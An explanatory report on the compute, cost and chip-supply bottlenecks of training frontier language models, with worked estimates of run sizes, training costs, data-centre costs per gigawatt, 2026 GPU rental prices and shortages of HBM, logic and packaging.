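# Hardware and compute bottlenecks in training frontier language models

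## What a training run is and how its size is calculated

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Companies train a model by repeatedly adjusting the billions or trillions of numbers inside it until its predictions are good. A training run is this process from start to finish. For a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time of its release, a run lasts months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

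These chips are accelerators, or AI chips, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common, but Google and Amazon design their own, called the TPU and Trainium respectively. A fast network links the accelerators into a cluster so that they can work on one run. The size of the run a company can do depends on how many accelerators it can get, pay for, supply with electricity and keep working together, and on what else it wants to use them for. These limits are usually compared in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part.

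### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

Training starts with pre-training, for which the developer collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then compares these probabilities with the actual next token to compute the loss, a number that is high when the model gave that token a low probability. The program works backwards through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. It repeats these steps on more text.

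Each token takes roughly six FLOP per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 FLOP by 4.05×10^11 parameters by 1.56×10^13 tokens gives about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, lists the same figure in its public database.

In reinforcement learning, the later stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and a checker, often another program, scores the results. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that approaches that scored well become more likely. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, because the model writes long answers, often many for the same task. This stage used to be a small part of the total computing, but it grew with the arrival of reasoning models, which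 learn to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, compared with 6 a year for models without this kind of reasoning, according to its *Trends in AI*.

Training compute is the total FLOP of both stages of the final training run. It excludes earlier experiments, which can use more compute than the run itself. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, argued that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but that developing GPT-5, experiments included, probably took more compute in total. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and did not want to take the time to scale up the later stages of training. Epoch AI also predicted that the next flagship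 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released that flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run ever, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Why developers want larger runs

Scaling laws describe how loss falls predictably as compute grows. If a developer trains a series of small models with increasing compute and plots their losses, the points lie close to a smooth curve, which the developer can extend to estimate the likely loss of a much bigger run before paying for it. The curve flattens as compute grows. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that language models' loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowered the loss by about 11 per cent, and lowering it by a further 11 per cent took a hundred times the starting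 amount. Developers keep paying for bigger runs because small drops in loss have tended to bring large gains in what a model can do, but size alone does not guarantee those gains. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* pointed out. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had already made.

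### The formula

Four quantities multiplied together give the size of a run:

training compute = number of accelerators × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The number of accelerators is the number of chips working on the run at once. Peak FLOP per second is the maker's specified speed, which a chip would reach only if it never had to wait. This speed depends on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) a chip uses to store each number. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that has become the field's standard for comparison, peaks at 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is usually well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for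 data. The last term is the length of the run in seconds, with 86,400 seconds in a day.

At 16-bit precision and 35 per cent utilisation, an H100 delivers 0.35 × 9.89×10^14, or about 3.5×10^14, FLOP per second. Dividing a run of 5×10^26 FLOP by that speed gives 1.44×10^12 accelerator-seconds, or about 400 million accelerator-hours. The run would take almost 46,000 years on a single H100 and about 167 days on a cluster of 100,000.

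A change in one term of the formula can offset a change in another. The same run takes 84 days on 200,000 chips if utilisation stays at 35 per cent, which is far from guaranteed in a larger cluster. On 100,000 chips, raising utilisation from 35 to 40 per cent shortens the run by about three weeks, to 146 days.

Companies now own many kinds of accelerator that run at different speeds, so analysts convert them to a common measure, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power that matches the peak speed of one H100. A GPU from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation peaks at about 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so it counts as roughly two and a half. Epoch AI put the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. On paper, Colossus 2 could finish the 5×10^26 FLOP run in 11 days.

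That figure is an upper limit, because the conversion uses peak speed and ignores memory and networking, which determine whether a million chips can work on one model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, avoided this problem by assuming many runs side by side. Lee calculated that in December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so that is roughly 4×10^26 FLOP a month, or most of the compute needed for one 5×10^26 FLOP run.

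### How run sizes have grown

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. The largest runs have grown by a factor of about 10,000 over that period.

The estimated growth rate depends somewhat on which models and years are included, though growth is fast and exponential in every case. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, found growth of about fourfold a year. When the study included AlphaGo and related game-playing systems, which used enormous amounts of compute for their time, the best fit was a slowdown in 2018 followed by growth of 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year across AI models of all kinds over the longer period since 2010.

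Since the size of a run is a product, its growth splits into the growth of each term. Epoch AI fitted separate trends for the period since 2018:

| Term in the formula | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | about 33% |
| Peak speed of each accelerator | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | about 27% |

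The shares are calculated from logarithms because the terms multiply. The medians multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured directly over the same period, because the institute does not know all three figures for every model. For the models where it does, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, close to the direct measurement. Utilisation may have added perhaps 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

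Extra chips account for the largest share of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI put their contribution at 40 per cent for the ten largest models and 48 per cent for the five largest. Run length cannot keep growing by half each year for long. If it stopped growing and nothing else changed, a developer would have to increase its chip count about 2.6-fold a year, instead of 1.7-fold, to stay on the same trend.

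### The largest runs by late 2026

Developers seldom publish the size of their runs, so outsiders estimate it. The best estimates start from the number of parameters and tokens, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Where neither is available, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database grades its records by accuracy. A "confident" record should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within 10 and a "speculative" one to within 30.

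Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 4.6×10^26 for Grok 3, from February 2025. Its report *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) named Grok 3 as the first model in its records above 10^26 FLOP and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. Grok 4 followed at about 5×10^26 and was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's listing of September 2026. The forum analysis *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that pre-training Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, took 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. Using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be 2×10^26 to 5×10^26 FLOP, not counting reinforcement learning.

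In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Estimates for 2026 models are already around that size. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gives one such estimate for Anthropic's Mythos and a model code-named Spud. It assumes that the developer used 300 megawatts of electrical capacity for the run, enough to power about 200,000 H100s. Together, those chips can perform at most 4×10^20 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, so three months at 40 per cent utilisation gives 1.3×10^27 FLOP.

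That total looks like more than double Grok 4's, but much of the difference comes from precision. An 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, just as a 16-bit one does, but takes about half the machine time. Running 200,000 H100s for three months uses about 440 million accelerator-hours, only about 10% more than the 400 million in the 5×10^26 example, so two runs with very different FLOP totals can use nearly the same amount of hardware time.

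OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies them as Blackwell chips. The length of the run is less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports 90 to 120 days without naming a source, and it is unclear whether those days include reinforcement learning. With 100,000 chips at 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second and 35 per cent utilisation, the formula gives 7×10^26 to 9×10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI used 8-bit numbers throughout, the total doubles to between 1.4×10^27 and 1.8×10^27 FLOP. The largest finished run as of late 2026 therefore probably used between 5×10^26 and 2×10^27 FLOP.

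Even the top of that range is below the trend. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would have produced a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP by September 2026. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because one model is a poor starting point for a trend line and an unannounced run may be larger than any of these. OpenAI's next model may also close the gap. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects it to train on 400,000 GPUs, though he has given no date. If those were Blackwell chips running at 35 per cent utilisation, 100 days of training would use 3×10^27 FLOP.

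## What a cluster and a run cost

A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs several billion dollars, but estimates for a large training run on it are usually between a few hundred million and about one billion dollars. The figures differ because the purchase price covers the whole cluster, while the amortised cost of a run is the part of that price that the run uses up. A run can also be priced at the rental rate, which is what someone else would charge for the same chips over the same hours.

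### Purchase price, amortised cost and rental price

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated all three for dozens of frontier models released up to the end of 2023. The purchase price is the simplest:

purchase price = number of accelerators × price of one accelerator, with its share of the server and network

One estimate multiplies the price of a bare GPU by 1.64 to cover the rest of its server, and by a further 1.23 for the network between servers, so a finished cluster costs about twice as much as the chips in it.

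The amortised cost depends on how fast the hardware loses value:

amortised cost = value of one accelerator at the start of the run × (accelerator-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32, plus electricity

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the middle term is the number of years of chip time that the run uses. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value because newer chips do more computation per dollar. Cottier and colleagues calculated this rate by multiplying the past improvement in GPUs, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, by the natural logarithm of 10. At that rate, a chip that cost $100 is worth $72 a year later.

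Renting needs only one multiplication:

rental price = accelerator-hours × price per accelerator-hour

For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated a purchase price of $800 million for the hardware and an amortised cost of $40 million for the training run. A company must raise the purchase price before it can start, but the run costs it only the amortised amount if it has other uses for the chips afterwards. On average, rental prices were about twice the amortised costs. A cloud company's price also has to cover its building, idle hours and profit. Large developers usually own their chips or negotiate rates below the public ones.

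The same formulas give the cost of the 5×10^26 FLOP run from the previous section, which takes 400 million accelerator-hours, or 167 days on 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size needs about 150 megawatts, of which roughly 115 reach the servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt of server power and everything else, including the building, at $14 billion. That gives about $35,000 per chip for hardware, which is a rough figure because Epoch AI's number describes a typical data centre, not one full of H100s.

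| Measure | What it covers | Estimate for the 5×10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | All computing hardware in the cluster | $3.5 billion ($5.1 billion with the building and power equipment) |
| Amortised cost | Hardware value lost during the run, plus about $40 million of electricity | $0.56 billion |
| Rental price | 400 million hours at $2 to $3 | $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion |

These figures exclude salaries and the experiments before the final run. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They found that research staff, including their pay in company shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost, and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

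### Why Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is lower

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a run of about 5×10^26 FLOP, cost $490 million. It reached that figure by multiplying 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. As a check, it calculated an amortised cost with electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and got $490 million again.

Most of the gap between $490 million and $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion comes from the number of hours. At $2 an hour, going from 246 million to 400 million hours adds about $310 million, which brings the total to $0.8 billion. The rest comes from the hourly price, since each extra dollar adds $400 million to a run of 400 million hours.

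The 400 million hours assume that the chips achieve 35 per cent of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers. To do 5×10^26 FLOP in 246 million hours, they would have to achieve 57 per cent, which is high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections, and less for reinforcement learning. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the run, which would lower the required utilisation towards 29 per cent of the higher 8-bit peak. Alternatively, Epoch AI's estimate of the FLOP or the hours may be off, because it based both largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls vague.

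Denain and Wu also assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across both their ranges, a 5×10^26 run would cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion, so a single cost figure is of little use without the utilisation and hourly price used to calculate it.

### What a gigawatt of data centre costs

Companies now plan their largest sites in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the electricity use of a million American homes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

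Epoch AI modelled a site owned by an American hyperscaler, powered entirely from the grid and filled with Nvidia's Blackwell GB200 servers. The gigawatt refers to the computing equipment alone, and cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent. To compare up-front and running costs, Epoch AI converted the up-front cost into a yearly charge that covers depreciation and the return investors expect. On this basis, each $100 of servers and networking costs $24 a year, and each $100 of building costs $13, because buildings last longer. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year, of which servers make up 60 per cent, or about $5 billion.

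Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7 per cent of the total, at Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71 per cent. It costs much less than the chips, but getting a grid connection can delay a project for years.

The investment firm Bernstein published a more detailed breakdown of the up-front cost in October 2025. Techflie (2025), a blog, gives its total of $35 billion per gigawatt, and *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* lists many of the smaller items:

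| Item | Share of up-front cost | Amount out of $35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Network switches | 3% | $1.1 billion |
| Network cards, data-processing chips and copper cables | 2–3% each | $0.7–1.1 billion each |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | $0.4–0.5 billion |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| Backup power supplies | 4% | $1.4 billion |
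| Cooling | 4% | $1.4 billion |

Mechanical and electrical systems, including generators, transformers and backup supplies, make up close to a third of the cost. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's gross profit alone is nearly 30 per cent of the total.

Memory has no row of its own because most of it is inside the accelerators. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, made up 63 per cent of AI chip makers' spending on components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. But Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Observer (2026), so high-bandwidth memory is perhaps a sixth of the price a buyer pays for one of its chips.

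Costs per gigawatt are rising with each chip generation. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, put the cost of a gigawatt of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, at $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site would hold 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million per rack, about half of it for the 72 GPUs at $55,000 each, as Tom's Hardware reported. Foxconn's estimate of the site's electricity bill, $1.3 billion a year, is twice what Epoch AI's inputs give. A gigawatt site would have to run at full power all year and pay about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour to reach that figure. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a round figure of $50 billion per gigawatt in October 2026, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* (2026).

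Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a much lower figure on a podcast that month, roughly $15 billion a gigawatt. This probably excludes the computers, although Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, treats it as the price of a complete site. Foxconn's $47 billion figure includes $32 billion for racks, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else, and Epoch AI's 2025 breakdown has $14 billion for the same items.

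A gigawatt can power about 480,000 Blackwell GPUs, going by the ratio in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. If those chips run all year, the $8.5 billion yearly cost of a gigawatt works out to about $2 per GPU-hour for the owner, or 80 cents per H100-equivalent hour. At that rate, the 5×10^26 run would cost about $320 million on Blackwell chips, compared with the $560 million estimated for H100s.

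### How the cost of a run has grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs, including electricity, grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. The growth rate rose to about threefold when the researchers excluded models trained on Google's TPUs, which Google had never sold and whose cost they had to guess. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027, extending the 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4's cost of $40 million.

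More recent estimates of the pace differ. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were rising 3.5-fold a year. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database at each date and finds that its cost grew only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, roughly doubling each year. Over the same period, the old trend of 2.4-fold a year would have produced about an eighteenfold increase, and 3.5-fold a year about a 65-fold increase. GPT-4 was unusually expensive for its time, which explains part of the difference. The database also has cost estimates for only some models, so the chart could be missing a costlier run.

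GPT-6 Astra fits the slower path. If it took 100,000 Blackwell chips 90 to 120 days, as press reports suggest, the run cost about $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion at the owner's rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Grok 4 cost about the same more than a year earlier, for a run that probably did less computation. The projected billion-dollar run has therefore probably not happened yet by amortised cost, though a 5×10^26 FLOP run on H100s would already cost more than $1 billion at late-2026 rents. A 100-day run on 400,000 Blackwell chips, the number Huang expects for OpenAI's next model, would cost about $1.9 billion at the owner's rate.

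Training costs are rising because developers enlarge their runs faster than chips improve in performance per dollar. The cost of a run is its training compute divided by the computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49-fold. Costs should therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5. A developer with a fixed budget could enlarge its runs by only about half each year, and would need four years to match one year's growth in frontier training compute.

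Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

### Rental prices in 2026

A developer that rents older chips has not seen these gains. SemiAnalysis publishes a monthly index of what customers pay for an H100 on a one-year contract. It surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks their answers against actual deals. The index price rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By October 2026 it was up 60 per cent on the year, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. A 60 per cent rise from $1.70 gives about $2.70.

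Other measures agree reasonably well. An index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The index had passed $2 in late January, so a 35 per cent rise also gives about $2.70. Rents for some newer chips rose much faster, by 120 per cent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, and by 160 per cent for the H200, an H100 with more memory.

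Advertised prices are higher. EconoTimes gives a median of $3.53 across 36 listings for on-demand H100s. SemiAnalysis argues that such listings are a poor guide, because most of the market runs on negotiated contracts of six months or longer and listed prices often change only after contract prices do.

The hourly price also leaves out how long a renter must commit and how much they must pay up front. Cloud providers now often ask for multi-year contracts with as much as 30 per cent up front, according to the Wall Street Journal story. SemiAnalysis (2026) reported that by mid-2026 only a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted up to the full contract value in advance.

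Existing customers are paying more too. Observer reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November 2026 that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Her figure is a maximum, and Nvidia benefits when its old chips look valuable. In April, SemiAnalysis had described H100 contracts renewing at the same rates customers signed two or three years earlier. Even that surprised most of the industry, which had expected H100 rents to fall steeply once Blackwell chips arrived.

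Renting H100s for the run of 400 million hours cost about $680 million at October 2025 prices and about $1.1 billion a year later. Chip makers cannot produce new accelerators fast enough, so buyers who cannot get Blackwell chips bid up the price of older ones. An H100 rents for about $2.74 an hour, more than three times the 80 cents that the same computing power costs the owner of a Blackwell data centre.

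### What rising rents do to depreciation

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected working life as a yearly charge called depreciation. Assuming a longer life lowers the charge and raises reported profit. In January 2025 Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. That cut its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley. Critics of such accounting say AI chips become uncompetitive in about three years.

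The chips last much longer than that. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) estimates their physical life at seven to nine years. Operators of Delta, an academic cluster, had to replace only 0.36 per cent of the A100s, the generation before the H100, and 0.82 per cent of the H100s per year, although the H100 figure is based on 146 days of data. Google Cloud's last P100 GPUs still worked when it shut them down in September 2026, nine years after their launch.

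Most of the argument is therefore about how long a chip stays profitable, and 2026 rents support the longer estimates. Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9 to 143 per cent above what they would be if each chip lost its value evenly over six years. The neocloud CoreWeave has a contract to rent out A100s, a 2020 design, into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Zuckerberg said in October that even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier. Huang thinks a working life of eight years is more likely than the four people used to assume. Both men have a financial stake in the answer, but the rents and contracts come from customers who had an incentive to pay less.

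Rising rents also undermine the amortised cost formula. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses 28 per cent of its value a year. If an H100 holds its value through a 167-day run, the formula's estimate falls from $560 million to little more than the electricity bill. But the owner could have rented the chips out for $1.1 billion over the same hours, and training a model meant giving up that income, less the costs of serving a customer. In a shortage, the rental price is the better guide to what a run costs, even for a company that owns all its chips.

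That holds only while the shortage lasts. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, told Observer that nobody knows how long the pricing power will last. If new chips become plentiful, H100 rents should fall towards the cost of the same computing power on newer hardware, around 80 cents an hour by the estimate above. How long the equipment lasts would then matter a great deal to its owners. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years, and about $13 billion if it lasts three.

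## Why there are not enough accelerators

Rents for old chips rose in 2026 because buyers wanted more accelerators than the industry could make. Production is still growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power that chip makers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. But every accelerator needs several components that only a few companies can make, and a shortage of any one of them limits how many chips can be finished.

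### From wafer to rack

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators and send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC starts with a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon, and prints many copies of the processor on it, layer by layer. Each copy is a logic die, the part of the accelerator that does the arithmetic. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chip makers label each generation of the process in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. TSMC makes Blackwell's dies on a 4 nm process and Rubin's on a 3 nm one.

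Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies on top of one another.

TSMC tests the finished logic wafer and cuts it into dies, which takes one to four weeks. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers put several in one accelerator. A Blackwell GPU has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. TSMC sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose dense wiring carries data between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because a failed package can also ruin the dies and memory inside it.

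Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. Epoch AI places logic die production roughly 16 weeks before shipment and packaging roughly 8 weeks before. An accelerator that shipped on 1 December 2026 therefore used logic capacity in the second week of August and packaging capacity in early October. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a related dataset gives a logic lead time of only 10 weeks, measured from the day the wafer is finished.

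Server makers then mount the accelerators in racks with ordinary processors, network switches, storage, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia's largest customers got their first Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time Blackwell took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Even when every component is ready on time, getting from the logic line to a working rack takes about five months.

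### The scarcest component sets the output

A factory cannot make up for missing memory with extra logic dies. For a chip built like Blackwell, the number of finished accelerators is the smallest of three quantities:

accelerators = minimum of (logic dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging slots)

Suppose that in one month a designer can get 240,000 good logic dies, 800,000 stacks of HBM and 110,000 packaging slots. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens when one supply grows and the others do not:

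| Case | Logic is enough for | HBM is enough for | Packaging is enough for | Accelerators made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 120,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 100,000 |
| 20% more logic dies | 144,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 100,000 |
| 20% more HBM | 120,000 | 120,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 |

The extra logic dies add nothing. The extra memory raises output by only 10 per cent, because packaging then runs out.

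The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also limits what AI companies could gain from a slump in phone sales. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that smartphones would use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. If TSMC gave a quarter of those to AI chips, it could make the logic for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or for 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. But each Rubin also needs 288 gigabytes of HBM. By the same analysis's figures, 700,000 of them would need about 5 per cent of a year's HBM demand, and suppliers had already sold nearly all the HBM they could make.

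### How Epoch AI measured the shortage of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

The companies do not publish these shares, so Epoch AI estimated supply and demand separately. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90 per cent of the market. For packaging, it took analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between. It measured HBM in dollars, starting from Micron's estimates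 of the whole market ($18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025).

To estimate demand, Epoch AI first calculated how many chips each designer had sold by dividing revenue by average prices. It added the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, then multiplied by the dies, memory and packaging that each type of chip needs, allowing for defects. It also shifted the supply figures by the lead times, so that it compared chips sold in 2025 with the components available when TSMC was making them. The adjusted supply was 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers, 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. Because most inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and reported the median.

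The estimate leaves out any inventories at Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their share a little. More importantly, a high share does not prove a shortage. Almost nobody except AI chip designers buys HBM or CoWoS packaging, so these four companies would take most of the supply even in a glut. Better evidence of a shortage is that the memory makers had sold nearly all their output and customers were offering to pay for new production lines. The low share for logic is more informative because phones, PCs and network equipment used most of those wafers, so AI companies could outbid other buyers.

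### How the tightest component changed

Packaging was the component in shortest supply in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC almost doubled its capacity during 2025, and their share fell to 80–85 per cent.

By then memory was running short. Nvidia's B300, a later version of Blackwell, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200, and the memory on Google's chips grew similarly. Chinese companies had also been large buyers until American export controls shut them out. Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. The four American designers bought the memory this freed, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all the world's HBM. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024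 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

These shortages arose even though the supply of every component was growing:

| Component | Start of period | End of period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers per quarter, early 2024 to late 2025 | 80,000 | 445,000 | 5.6× |
| 4 and 5 nm wafers per quarter, early 2024 to late 2025 | 386,000 | 640,000 | 1.7× |
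| CoWoS wafers per month, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 13,000–16,000 | 65,000–75,000 | about 5× |
| HBM sales per quarter, early 2024 to late 2025 | $2.5 billion | $11.2 billion | 4.5× |

These are Epoch AI's estimates. The HBM row reflects changes in price as well as volume.

Logic chips also became scarce in 2026. Until then, phones and PCs used most 3 nm wafers. That year Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and most of Google's TPUs moved to 3 nm, as did the processors and network chips in the same racks. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. TSMC's revenue is consistent with that estimate. The 3 nm process's share rose from 25 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 33 per cent in the third, according to a Taiwanese investment magazine's report on the results (周, 2026, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*).

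The packaging shortage eased over the same period, partly because TSMC's customers found other suppliers. Amkor and ASE can do similar work, and Google and Amazon have begun to use an Intel packaging method. TSMC also has little reason to build packaging lines for dies that it cannot make. Analysts expect its CoWoS capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 40 per cent more than a year earlier.

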